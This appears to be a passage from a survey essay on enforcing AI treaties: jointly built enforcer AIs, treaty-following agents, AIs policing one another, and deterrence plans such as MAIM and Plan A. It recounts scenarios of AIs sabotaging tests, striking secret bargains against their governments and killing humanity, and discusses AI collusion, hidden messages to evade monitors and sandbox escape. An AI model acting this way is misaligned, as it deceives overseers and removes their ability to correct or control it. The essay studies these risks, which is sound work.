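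Whether this works depends on how evenly matched the two countries are. If infrastructure counts as military strength and each country has 1 unit, then when 30 percent of the defector's infrastructure runs the new AI, the defector controls 0.7 units and faces 1.3. Between equals, the defector is outmatched as soon as the replacement begins. But a defector that starts with 5 units to its rival's 1 still controls 3.5 units at 30 percent and faces 2.5, and it keeps its advantage until 40 percent of its infrastructure runs the new AI. A defector twice as strong as its rival keeps its advantage until 25 percent. However strong the defector is, it loses its advantage before the replacement reaches half.

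Unequal computing power is a real concern, because in one of the scenario's two endings the American company has five times as much as its Chinese rival, or 5 units to 1. The stronger side could close the gap by replacing its first 40 percent, or 2 units, before the weaker side begins. It would then have 3 units under its own control, and if the new AI secretly favored the weaker side, that side would also have 3. Going first is therefore safe only for a country that is confident in the new system.

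The calculation also assumes that strength is spread evenly across the infrastructure. In the scenario, the two countries can replace their most important chips first, so that defecting would harm the defector sooner. This could be risky. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, states can trade territory that affects their strength without going to war, as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. Control over a country's nuclear forces might be such a concession, and the parties would have to hand it over in parts or at the same time.

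### The treaty in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues also tell a story in which the scheme leads to disaster. In the ending where neither country slows down, the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, both pursue goals that their makers never intended. They persuade their governments to build enormous robot armies. In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the buildup and, at the AIs' suggestion, to replace both systems with Consensus-1, an AI that is supposed to want both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 design it together, and both countries replace their chips under international monitoring.

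The countries keep the agreement and never go to war. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between the real goals of the AIs that designed it. It has no rival, so it can wait. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The inspectors could confirm that the chips were running Consensus-1, but this did not reveal its goals.

The scenario's other ending is more hopeful, but it also contains a treaty in which one party is deceived. Here the American company slows down and builds Safer-4, an AI that is loyal to its overseers. American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably not loyal and offer to prove it if China lets them see its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They run tests that Safer-4 designed and older AIs administer, and DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it sabotaged the tests.

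DeepCent-2 then offers Safer-4 a secret bargain in which DeepCent-2 will abandon China and the two AIs will divide the resources in space, with Safer-4 getting most of them. The AIs draft a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 will appear to enforce the decoy but will actually enforce the secret bargain, and neither new orders nor retraining can override this. The White House learns about the secret bargain, while Beijing hears only about the decoy. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a coup with the help of drones, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

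The scenario is fiction, so it can't show how likely such a betrayal is, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as a forecast rather than a recommendation. Their appendix also assumes that people have already learned to make superintelligent AIs pursue the goals they are given. If people can align an AI to a company's rules, the argument goes, they can align it to a treaty. But in both endings, at least one government relies on an AI that nobody has aligned in this way. A jointly built enforcer therefore requires both a good method of replacement and AI negotiators that their own states can trust, because otherwise those states have no reason to trust the enforcer the negotiators build.

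### AI agents that refuse to breach a treaty

A less drastic design grew out of proposals for law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal's model is the law of agency, which covers employees and others who act on someone's behalf. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still responsible for it, so employers cannot freely profit from crimes by having others commit them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes research on AI that obeys the law as an emerging field called legal alignment.

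Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to states in *Treaty-Following AI*. A treaty-following agent generally does what its government tells it but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. It might otherwise do any kind of military, economic or intelligence work. Governments would keep their own agents, and no shared AI would have authority over them.

The proposal responds to a problem that AI agents may create. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe AI "henchmen", which are loyal to a government but will break its treaties whenever they think this would help it. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution, but AI agents may do none of these things and may be better at hiding what they have done. In experiments, people behaved less honestly when they delegated to machines, and machines complied with requests to cheat more often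 than human agents did. Other countries could not tell whether a henchman had acted on orders, so even a government that meant to keep its word would struggle to prove it.

Treaty-following agents might also help when power is shifting between countries. A country that leads in AI could promise to share the benefits with countries that lag behind, perhaps to keep them from attacking or racing to catch up. The lagging countries would doubt this promise for the same reason that A doubts B's. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that agents bound to the treaty would make the commitment nearly irrevocable.

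The proposal requires the states to agree on an official text, which the agents treat as a limit on the goals they may accept and the means they may use. The agents can follow this text without respecting the law or fearing punishment. AI companies already train their systems on written principles in a similar way, and states could replace those principles with their treaty.

Because AI agents can consult very long documents, the text could be far more detailed than an ordinary treaty. It might set different obligations for particular military bases, data centers or undersea cables, and close loopholes that the drafters found by trying to exploit them. It could also include rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears. But Maas and Olasunkanmi recognize that states may not agree on so much detail, and that a longer text creates more opportunities for provisions to conflict.

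New treaties have an advantage over existing law because states can write them with AI agents in mind and define violations by what the agents do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules that keep people from manipulating financial markets. Many existing laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to an AI.

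### How an agent would interpret the treaty

Before acting, the agent would check how its goal or plan might violate the treaty. It would find the relevant provisions, consider the plausible readings, and consult earlier rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. A full legal analysis of every action would take too much computation, so agents might reuse earlier conclusions or ask a specialized legal agent about difficult cases.

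The usual rules for reading a treaty come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires interpreting a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of its purpose. Suppose a treaty forbids cyberattacks on power grids, and a general orders an AI agent to corrupt the weather forecasts that a rival's grid operators use. The agent would not touch the grid itself, so the words alone might permit the attack. But if the preamble lists protecting civilians' electricity as a purpose of the treaty, the agent should refuse. It should also consider annexes, later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, or the result would be absurd, Article 32 allows the agent to consult the records of the negotiations.

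Nothing in the convention expressly prevents an AI from interpreting a treaty in this way. AI systems have also shown some skill at it. In 2025, researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, with a few close to perfect, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organization and style.

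Even an agent with better legal skills may give reasons other than the ones it acted on. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested AI models, the models correctly described how to identify customary international law but did not use that method to reach their answers. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states might accept this if the agents reliably reached acceptable conclusions in tests, much as people evaluate human judges by the consistency of their rulings. The comparison is weaker for agents that behave well only when they suspect they are being tested. A more capable agent could also produce justifications so sophisticated that no human lawyer could find the flaws in them.

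Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, include treaty-following AI in a survey of eleven attempts to define or govern AI agents. They argue that such texts often wrongly describe word prediction as deliberation, and that regulators should look at the instructions, permissions and surrounding software that determine what an agent can do. This approach could work for some treaty obligations. For example, an agent with no access to a rival's power grid can't attack it, however it interprets the treaty. But a general ban on helping with a coup covers too many different actions for permissions alone to prevent them.

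Each government will also want its agents to interpret the treaty in its favor. Government lawyers already do this, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that a state would deploy agents that disregard its interests. Small differences in interpretation might be tolerable, but larger ones could lead both sides to accuse each other of cheating while each believed it was complying.

Since agents consider how the parties have applied a treaty, a state might also tamper with that evidence by flooding the internet with false accounts of what the parties did. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to a pro-Russian network of websites that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI chatbots. In tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could protect their agents by restricting them to authenticated records.

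States can also change the default rules. They may give terms such as "self-replication" a special meaning, or set up a tribunal whose rulings bind every party's agents. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases so that agents have guidance before a crisis. It would also keep a human institution in charge of interpretation. But its rulings might drift from what the states intended, and the states might then withdraw.

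### Who is responsible for a breach

An AI agent may violate the treaty despite its training, and under current international law its government might not be responsible. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed the articles usually used to decide when the conduct of officials and others counts as an act of the state. The commission wrote them with people in mind, and its commentary requires that an act of the state involve "some action or omission by a human being or group".

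This gap could let governments escape blame and also make agents less reliable. A clever agent might reason that the treaty binds states and that, being neither a state nor an official, it may do as it likes.

Maas and Olasunkanmi reject making AI agents legal persons under international law, since this would separate the agents from the governments that ought to be responsible. They prefer to attribute the agents' conduct directly to the state. A government supplies its agents' computing power, gives them instructions and can shut them down, so they resemble other bodies that act under state control. A person's decision to deploy or instruct an agent might be enough to meet the commentary's requirement of human involvement. Other lawyers disagree and think this would require new law. The parties could avoid the dispute by accepting responsibility for their agents in the treaty.

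### Monitoring and loopholes

Many arms control proposals have failed because inspections strict enough to catch cheating would also expose military secrets. Maas and Olasunkanmi think AI agents that follow a treaty would reduce this problem. If a government's agents refuse orders that break the treaty, other countries have less need to monitor the orders its officials give.

They accept that this creates a different problem, because other countries now have to verify that the agents follow the treaty and continue to do so after every update. They also have to look for data centers that run other agents. Inspectors might compare an agent's weights with those of an approved model, or have a certified agent audit its legal judgments. These checks could reveal less than a full record of the agents' actions, but a country will still hesitate to give rivals access to the AI that runs its army.

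A government could also evade the treaty by passing a forbidden task to another department, or to a private company whose agents the treaty does not cover. The parties could respond by extending the treaty to all agents on their territory, through domestic laws or with treaty-following agents that police the others. A task can also be divided among agents so that none of them breaks a rule. One agent might map a network, another write software to enter it, and a third schedule the work, with each part appearing legal on its own. Maas and Olasunkanmi list this as an open problem. They also think the agents they examined were too unreliable for the design, which they intended for more capable systems.

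### How the two designs compare

| | Jointly built AI | Treaty-following AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds hard power | The joint AI, once it runs most of both sides' infrastructure | Each state, acting partly through its own agents |
| When a state orders a breach | The AI refuses and can use force against that state | The state's agents refuse, but people and other machines may still obey |
| After a successful breach | The AI fights the offender and searches for hidden data centers | Other states can protest, impose sanctions, suspend the treaty or fight |
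| How a state can leave | By defeating the AI | By withdrawing, or by retraining or replacing its agents |

The difference matters most to a declining power such as A. Suppose A accepts 0.6 of the pie and relies on B's treaty-following agents to keep the payments coming. A will notice quickly if B stops paying, but by then it can expect only 0.1 a year from war, so its threat to retaliate is weak and the agents have to prevent the breach. Their refusal to fight must reduce B's chance of victory from 0.8 to 0.5 or less, or B would still gain by going to war. This could happen if most of B's army consists of such agents and B can't replace them quickly, but not if B's human soldiers or a secret group of obedient AIs could fight in their place.

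A jointly built AI could protect one state even if its rival's whole government wanted to break the deal. But both states would have to give up the means to resist the AI, and they may find out too late that it is faulty. States with treaty-following agents could still correct a bad treaty or retrain a faulty agent. The humans in *AI 2027* couldn't correct Consensus-1, because by the time it betrayed them it controlled everything that could have stopped it.

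## Many AI systems that police one another

One way to avoid a betrayal like Consensus-1's is to divide enforcement among many AI systems, with none in charge. Each would watch the others, and together they would be strong enough to punish any member that broke the rules.

How much mutual policing helps depends on how different the AIs are. Suppose five AIs decide by majority vote whom to punish, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If each is corrupt independently of the others, the chance of a corrupt majority is a little under 1 percent. If the five are copies of one model, they will probably all be corrupt or all be sound, and the chance is still about 10 percent.

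### Social contracts that the members enforce

In the talk *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) considered how humans, AIs and hybrids of the two might live together when only some of them were built to cooperate. Omohundro wanted social contracts that the participants would enforce themselves. The contracts were meant to withstand collusion, deception, malicious members and systems that accidentally run out of control, and to preserve human values such as human rights and property rights.

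Some rules hardly need enforcement because anyone who breaks them alone is worse off. A driver who switches to the other side of the road alone will crash, and Sweden could change sides in 1967 only because everyone switched at once. But agents can often gain by breaking rules about weapons or property. The slides from the talk list several methods for such cases without explaining them, though most are based on familiar ideas from computer science and economics.

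AIs could police one another by revealing their source code and their utility functions, which rank the outcomes they pursue. Others could then read what an AI will do, whereas people can only promise to cooperate. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma use a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and cheats everyone else. They get 3 points each. A player who switches to a program that always cheats gets only 1, because the other player's program then cheats too. Cooperation can therefore last even if the players meet only once and nobody imposes a fine. Today's AIs can't easily make such commitments, because nobody can work out their behavior from their weights.

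A provably limited system comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot do certain things. For example, a robot factory might be proven unable to make weapons, whatever instructions it receives. The proof would apply only if nobody tampered with the machine.

Omohundro also wanted provably limited escrow agents. An escrow agent holds something for two parties until they meet agreed conditions. Rivals might trust one with secrets if it could do nothing else. Each rival could tell the agent the smallest share it would accept, and the agent would report only whether a deal was possible. The rivals would still have reason to exaggerate, so the agent would also need a way to check their claims.

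An inspection program in a data center might report whether anyone was training a banned AI and reveal nothing else about the work there. This would ease the old conflict in arms control between catching cheats and protecting military secrets.

The contracts would also cap any individual's power, since a group cannot punish a member that is stronger than the rest. A member with 40 percent of all power is weaker than the others combined, but they can defeat it only if they commit more than two-thirds of their strength. If they commit only half, no member can safely hold as much as a third of all power. Caps on individuals don't prevent alliances, and three members with 20 percent each can together defeat everyone else.

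Finally, the group would punish members who failed to punish. This is the usual answer to second-order free riding, but agents who would never punish can go unnoticed while nobody cheats, as in Sigmund and colleagues' model. If agents revealed their source code, the group could identify these members before it needed their help to punish a cheater.

Omohundro recognized that people would need AIs to design all this, and would have to trust those AIs first. He suggested starting with things that are simpler to verify, such as computer hardware isolated from its software and factories with proven limits.

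### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes an AI Leviathan, a group of many AIs, helped by humans, that give up some of their power in exchange for protection and order. It is modeled on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which a group bands together against anyone who tries to dominate it. The strongest male capuchin monkey eats first and takes the mates he wants, but human bullies have a harder time because their victims can form coalitions and a weak person with a pistol can kill a strong one.

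Hendrycks thinks this may be the best defense against an AI that is already malicious, but he sees several ways it could fail. If one AI were stronger than all the others combined, the coalition would be useless. Power might become as concentrated as wealth, and if advanced AIs have few weaknesses, weaker AIs might have no equivalent of the pistol to use against stronger ones. AIs that learn to cooperate against a tyrant might also cooperate against humans.

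To reduce that last danger, Hendrycks suggests making AIs depend on humans, much as corals and algae depend on each other. The coral shelters the algae, which give it up to 90 percent of the organic material they make. But humans may have little to offer advanced AIs, so designers would have to build in the dependence, and any AI that escaped it would have an advantage.

This worry comes from Hendrycks's broader argument about evolution. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI would have more options and would sometimes earn more, so other companies would copy it. AI generations could also be very short,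 which would leave little time to notice the trend and reverse it.

A Leviathan, or coalition of AIs that police one another, could help law-abiding AIs spread faster by making crime unprofitable. But selection also acts on the police, since an AI that devotes 5 percent of its resources to enforcement will grow more slowly than one that leaves the work to others. If Hendrycks is right about selection, the coalition will decay unless it reliably punishes shirkers.

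### Whether selection makes AIs selfish

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that an AI population could meet the three conditions without becoming selfish. Dogs meet these conditions too, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient, partly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. So it matters who controls reproduction, and companies currently decide which AIs to develop and release. They have reason to discard any that seem selfish or deceitful. This would not make every AI safe, since an army might select for lethality, just as some breeders have produced fighting dogs.

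An AI might also hide its selfishness to pass the companies' tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. This is a good objection to the evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out AIs acquiring hidden goals in another way, such as through a flaw in training.

Market competition is a stronger point in Hendrycks's favor, because no single breeder controls the market. Boudry and Friederich think that even ruthless competition need not favor selfish AIs, since people still choose the products. But customers may not know or care how an AI earned its profits.

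Both sides agree that if AIs escape human control and copy themselves, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral", selection could favor whatever helps an AI survive and spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that even if AIs design their own successors, humans will at first control reproduction by deciding which AIs get computing power.

Researchers now disagree mainly about how close that danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions. They distinguish "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when an AI system has become able to evolve.

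In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says present systems are fully domesticated but supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. If some escaped anyway, he would use domesticated AIs to hunt them down. Boudry, a critic of Hendrycks, therefore also sees a need for AI police, though only under human control. A commenter on the essay replied that an agent running on OpenAI models had already escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an escape casts doubt on how firmly humans control where AIs run, although it is not an example of evolution.

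### Rules for an economy of AI agents

The case for AI police doesn't depend on evolution, since a single malicious owner could release a dangerous AI. Some recent designs therefore focus on the rules under which agents do business. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how AI as capable as humans might first appear as a network of less capable agents. One agent might collect company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze them, while a fourth coordinates the work. Testing each agent alone could miss what they can do together.

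The proposal has four layers of protection: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. The agents would work in a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that an agent economy might instead emerge unplanned and with no effective boundary around it.

Every agent in the market would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legally responsible owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would deposit a stake, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Because the enforcer would already hold the money, it would not have to collect a fine from a powerful offender.

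If the overseer misses many cheats, the stake each agent deposits must be far larger than the gain from cheating. That may be practical for a trading program, but a state would have to deposit something worth more than it could gain by conquest, and someone would have to keep the state from taking it back.

Tomašev and colleagues would also limit how much computing power and influence any agent or group could accumulate. If transactions surged or one group began hoarding resources, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market. They worry that careful agents will lose business to reckless ones that are faster and less expensive. One remedy is a safety certificate that customers will pay extra for, but it only works if the certifier can measure safety.

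### Blocking, punishing and changing the rules

Researchers who study normative multi-agent systems, in which software agents are subject to rules, distinguish two methods of enforcement. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would. Sanctions leave agents able to break a rule but penalize them for doing so. Regimentation works even on an agent that punishment doesn't deter, but only if the designers can recognize a violation before it happens.

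*Institutional AI* (2026), a framework paper by Pierucci and colleagues, puts the rules in a public "governance graph" outside the agents. The graph shows each agent's legal status and the events that can change it. For example, one violation might move an agent from good standing to probation, and a second might suspend it. A program called the governance engine applies the rules and logs every change. A second *Institutional AI* paper (2026) tests such a graph on AI agents in a simulated market.

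*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) describes a framework that subtracts a sanction from an agent's payoff when the agent breaks a rule. If the sanction is greater than the most any agent could gain by breaking a rule, each agent does best to comply as long as the others do, even if it doesn't share the values behind the rules. But this assumes that the framework catches every violation.

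*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared written rules with guards that block forbidden actions. An AI planner had a confidential file belonging to an organization called Alpha. It could give the work to a specialist at Alpha, or earn more by sending the file to another organization, Beta. Alpha's rule forbade the transfer unless someone approved it or the planner removed sensitive material in an authorized way. Four AI models served as planners, with 384 total runs under each arrangement.

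| Arrangement | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed rule and the file's original permission | 7 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Guard that checks the original permission and any authorized changes | 0 |

The weaker guard failed because an ordinary change to the file, such as a new label, could make the transfer look legal. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. The stronger guard blocked attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the planner then finished the work legally. With the detailed written rule, the planners didn't try to break it. That is weak evidence about how an AI determined to cheat would behave, and a guard is the safer choice against such an AI. A single planner also made all the decisions, so the experiment did not test whether AIs can police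 one another.

Omohundro also wanted formal procedures for amending the social contract, along with "meta-constraints" on what an amendment could do. For example, a contract might require a three-quarters majority and forbid any amendment that takes away people's property. But voting is difficult to organize when members can copy themselves. An AI with one vote in a group of 100 would have a majority after making 99 copies, if each copy could vote.

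It is also unclear how much the agents should know about enforcement. *Institutional AI* makes the rules and the record of violations open to inspection, which helps honest agents comply and lets outsiders check the enforcer. Tomašev and colleagues would hide some of the triggers for intervention, because clever agents would otherwise stay just below them. This secrecy would also make it harder to tell whether the enforcer is applying the rules fairly.

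### When the police collude

A network of police can fail if its members protect one another or take bribes from those they are supposed to watch. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), companies collude most easily when a small group of them meets repeatedly, each can see what the others do and punish any that break the agreement, and outsiders pay little attention. AI police need much the same conditions to enforce rules, except for the lack of outside scrutiny.

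In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs learned to collude, keeping prices high without communicating. AI systems that police one another might similarly learn not to report each other if every report brought retaliation. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text, so an overseer could read everything they wrote and still miss an agreement.

Idowu and colleagues look for remedies in how people fight cartels. Sanctions could lower an AI's reward, take away its tools or exclude it from the market. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, collusion between pricing programs nearly disappeared as the penalty for charging above the market average rose. But high prices are easy to measure, and it is much harder to detect an inspector that deliberately overlooks a violation.

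Another remedy is leniency for the first colluder to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Suppose two AIs each gain 10 by colluding, and there is a one-in-five chance that an overseer will catch them and fine each 30. If both stay silent, each can expect an average of 10 − (30 ÷ 5) = 4. If one reports the other and receives immunity, it keeps the 10 and the other ends up with −20, so each has a reason to report first.

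A reward for reporting first may not stop two copies of the same model from colluding. If they expect to make the same choice, they will compare both staying silent with both reporting. Only one can be first, so if both report, each has an even chance of getting 10 or −20, an average of −5. Staying silent gives each copy 4, so they keep colluding. A mixture of models from different developers would make such collusion less likely, but models that learned from similar data might still think alike.

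People also prevent collusion by changing who knows what and who works with whom. Sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without them noticing immediately. AI police could similarly submit secret reports so that one could report another without the rest finding out, but a public log of every report would remove that secrecy. Agencies rotate inspectors so that they don't grow too close to an industry. AI inspectors could rotate too, though this would achieve little if each replacement were a copy of the last.

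Even when an overseer detects collusion, it may not know which agent to blame. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem. A harmful pattern can emerge from many small decisions, and investigators may be unable to tell whether an AI meant to coordinate or did so by accident. An overseer might know only that at least one agent in a pair cheated, and fine one of the two at random. An agent whose partner has already cheated then faces the same risk of a fine whether or not it cheats too, so the fine gives it no reason to stay honest.

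Punishment is also difficult when an agent can change its identity. After a ban on "Model A", its developer could alter 1 percent of the parameters and release "Model A.1" with a clean record. The registry and stakes in Tomašev and colleagues' design would help, because the owner would remain responsible and each new agent would need a deposit. But this relies on courts that can reach the owner, so it would fail if the owner were a powerful state or if the AI had escaped and had no owner.

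Strict rules against collusion could prevent AI systems from policing one another. A coalition that restrains a dangerous AI and a cartel that shuts out an honest competitor may both share information, agree on a target and refuse to deal with it, so someone has to decide which is which. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market needs some central infrastructure, and that powerful people or the AIs themselves might take control of it. Whoever controlled the registry could expel an honest agent or admit thousands of copies of a corrupt one, so rival powers would have to agree on who should run it.

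## Deterrence without a common enforcer

Rivals who can't agree on who should run an enforcer may still keep the peace by threatening one another. Nuclear powers have relied on such threats for decades without trusting each other or giving up their weapons. Two recent proposals apply deterrence to AI, with threats aimed mainly at data centers.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who also proposed the AI Leviathan, wrote the best-known plan for deterrence with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Under this plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligent AI first, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and as a last resort they could bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt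 and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, so they need no treaty.

A threat deters only if the other side expects its rival to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotage is fairly easy and that doing nothing could be disastrous, because the leading state might use its AI to subjugate everyone else or might lose control of it.

Suppose A and B hold 0.6 and 0.4 of something worth 1, and A would take all of it by finishing its project. If sabotage by B works 80 percent of the time, it saves B 0.32 on average, so B should go ahead unless it expects to lose more than that to retaliation. But A still has a 20 percent chance of gaining 0.4, which is worth 0.08 on average, so sabotage that only put A back where it started would not deter it. A must expect successful sabotage to leave it more than 0.1 worse off than when it started.

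If A then protects its data centers so well that sabotage works only half the time, the loss must exceed 0.4, or two-thirds of everything A has. The benefit of sabotage to B also falls to 0.2. B has to threaten something much more violent, and A has less reason to believe the threat.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper still presents deterrence as promising, especially if a catastrophe or one state's dominance seemed imminent, because both sides would slow down instead of racing. But it predicts that deterrence would delay advanced AI rather than stop it for good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing the danger of escalation by building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance which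 responses each side might use.

Deterrence is also difficult because satellite images don't show what a rival's data centers are running. B may act too late if it waits for proof, or destroy something harmless if it attacks on suspicion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely partly on espionage. They also suggest AI-assisted inspections that would check a project's limits without exposing its secrets, but states that admit such inspectors have already moved some way toward a treaty.

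It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI can improve through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to distinguish ordinary uses of AI from destabilizing projects, especially those in which AI improves itself with little human help. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so two states could accept this rule and still disagree about whether someone had broken it.

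### Tracked chips and monitored data centers

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, would write the threats into an agreement. Its *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the two countries sign the deal in 2029. Each regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator.

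Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, describes a scenario he helped write. The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centers. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent. The chips would go to licensed data centers, and each country could send auditors to the other's.

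Companies would have to publish records of their frontier research, including how they train their AIs. Data centers that serve customers would keep customers' conversations private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that public records are better than monthly inspections. A company could do a lot of forbidden work between inspections, or persuade a few officials that the work was harmless, but rival companies would read its records immediately and have strong reason to object.

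The auditors also need to know that the published records are true. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a method that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chips. Devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of a data center, and isolated machines rerun some of the work to check it. A small sample can be enough. If auditors rerun one computation in a million at random, an operator that runs 5 million forbidden ones has less than a 1 percent chance that none of them is checked. This assumes that rerunning a forbidden computation reveals that it is forbidden.

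Alexander thinks the necessary technology would take one or two years to prepare. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centers to run again.

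Alexander reports an estimate that a secret project using the 1.5 percent of chips nobody finds would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A breakthrough that allowed training on far fewer chips would shorten that time. Kokotajlo replies that if such a small project could build superintelligence in two years, the large data centers could do it in a few months, so having no deal would be even more dangerous. This is a good argument for trying to make a deal, but it doesn't make the deal any easier to enforce.

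### What would follow a breach

Most disputes under Plan A would begin with ordinary diplomacy. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but it frightens American regulators. The two countries' leaders bargain and threaten each other until both agree to ban the technology. If such talks failed, a country might impose tariffs or other penalties.

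The last resort is what AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the data centers that the other had built since the deal began. There are two ways to arrange this, and Kokotajlo would use both:

- Chips in each country's data centers would need regular codes from the other country, and would stop working if the codes stopped.
- Each country would build its new data centers abroad, near its rival. For example, American data centers might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory.

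Kokotajlo hopes this would destroy the chips without starting a world war. It would also remove the extra computing power both countries had built up during the deal, which could otherwise make a new race much faster than the one they had stopped.

Tom Davidson examines this last problem in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan restrains software while the number of chips keeps growing, so the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. A list of further work by Thomas Larsen, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, puts the figure at six, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Suppose the explosion would have taken a year in 2030:

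| When the deal breaks down | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Six times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 15 days | 10 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 7 hours |

At these speeds, a delay of a few days in detecting a breach could be fatal. The offender might also disable the shutdown codes, send troops to defend its data centers, or copy its AI elsewhere before the other side could act. A third power complicates enforcement further. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centers and China could reach the others, the United States would have to trust China to destroy those.

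Davidson's greatest concern is that nobody would carry out the threat to punish a breach. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a state from attacking, but in Plan A it would discourage a state from punishing a breach. Suppose China would lose 30 percent of everything it values if it punished the United States, because the Americans would retaliate. Even if the punishment removed the danger completely, China should tolerate any breach that it considers less than 30 percent likely to end in total ruin. If China came to depend more on AI and the loss rose to 60 percent, the Americans could commit much more dangerous breaches without being punished.

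The damage could be severe. Destroying data centers would achieve little if the offender's factories and robots could quickly replace them, so those would have to be destroyed too. Davidson thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would also fall further behind the United States. Under the plan, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. But both countries would keep some chips in storage in proportion to what they had before the deal, and China's stored chips would have only a tenth of the computing power of the United States' stored chips.

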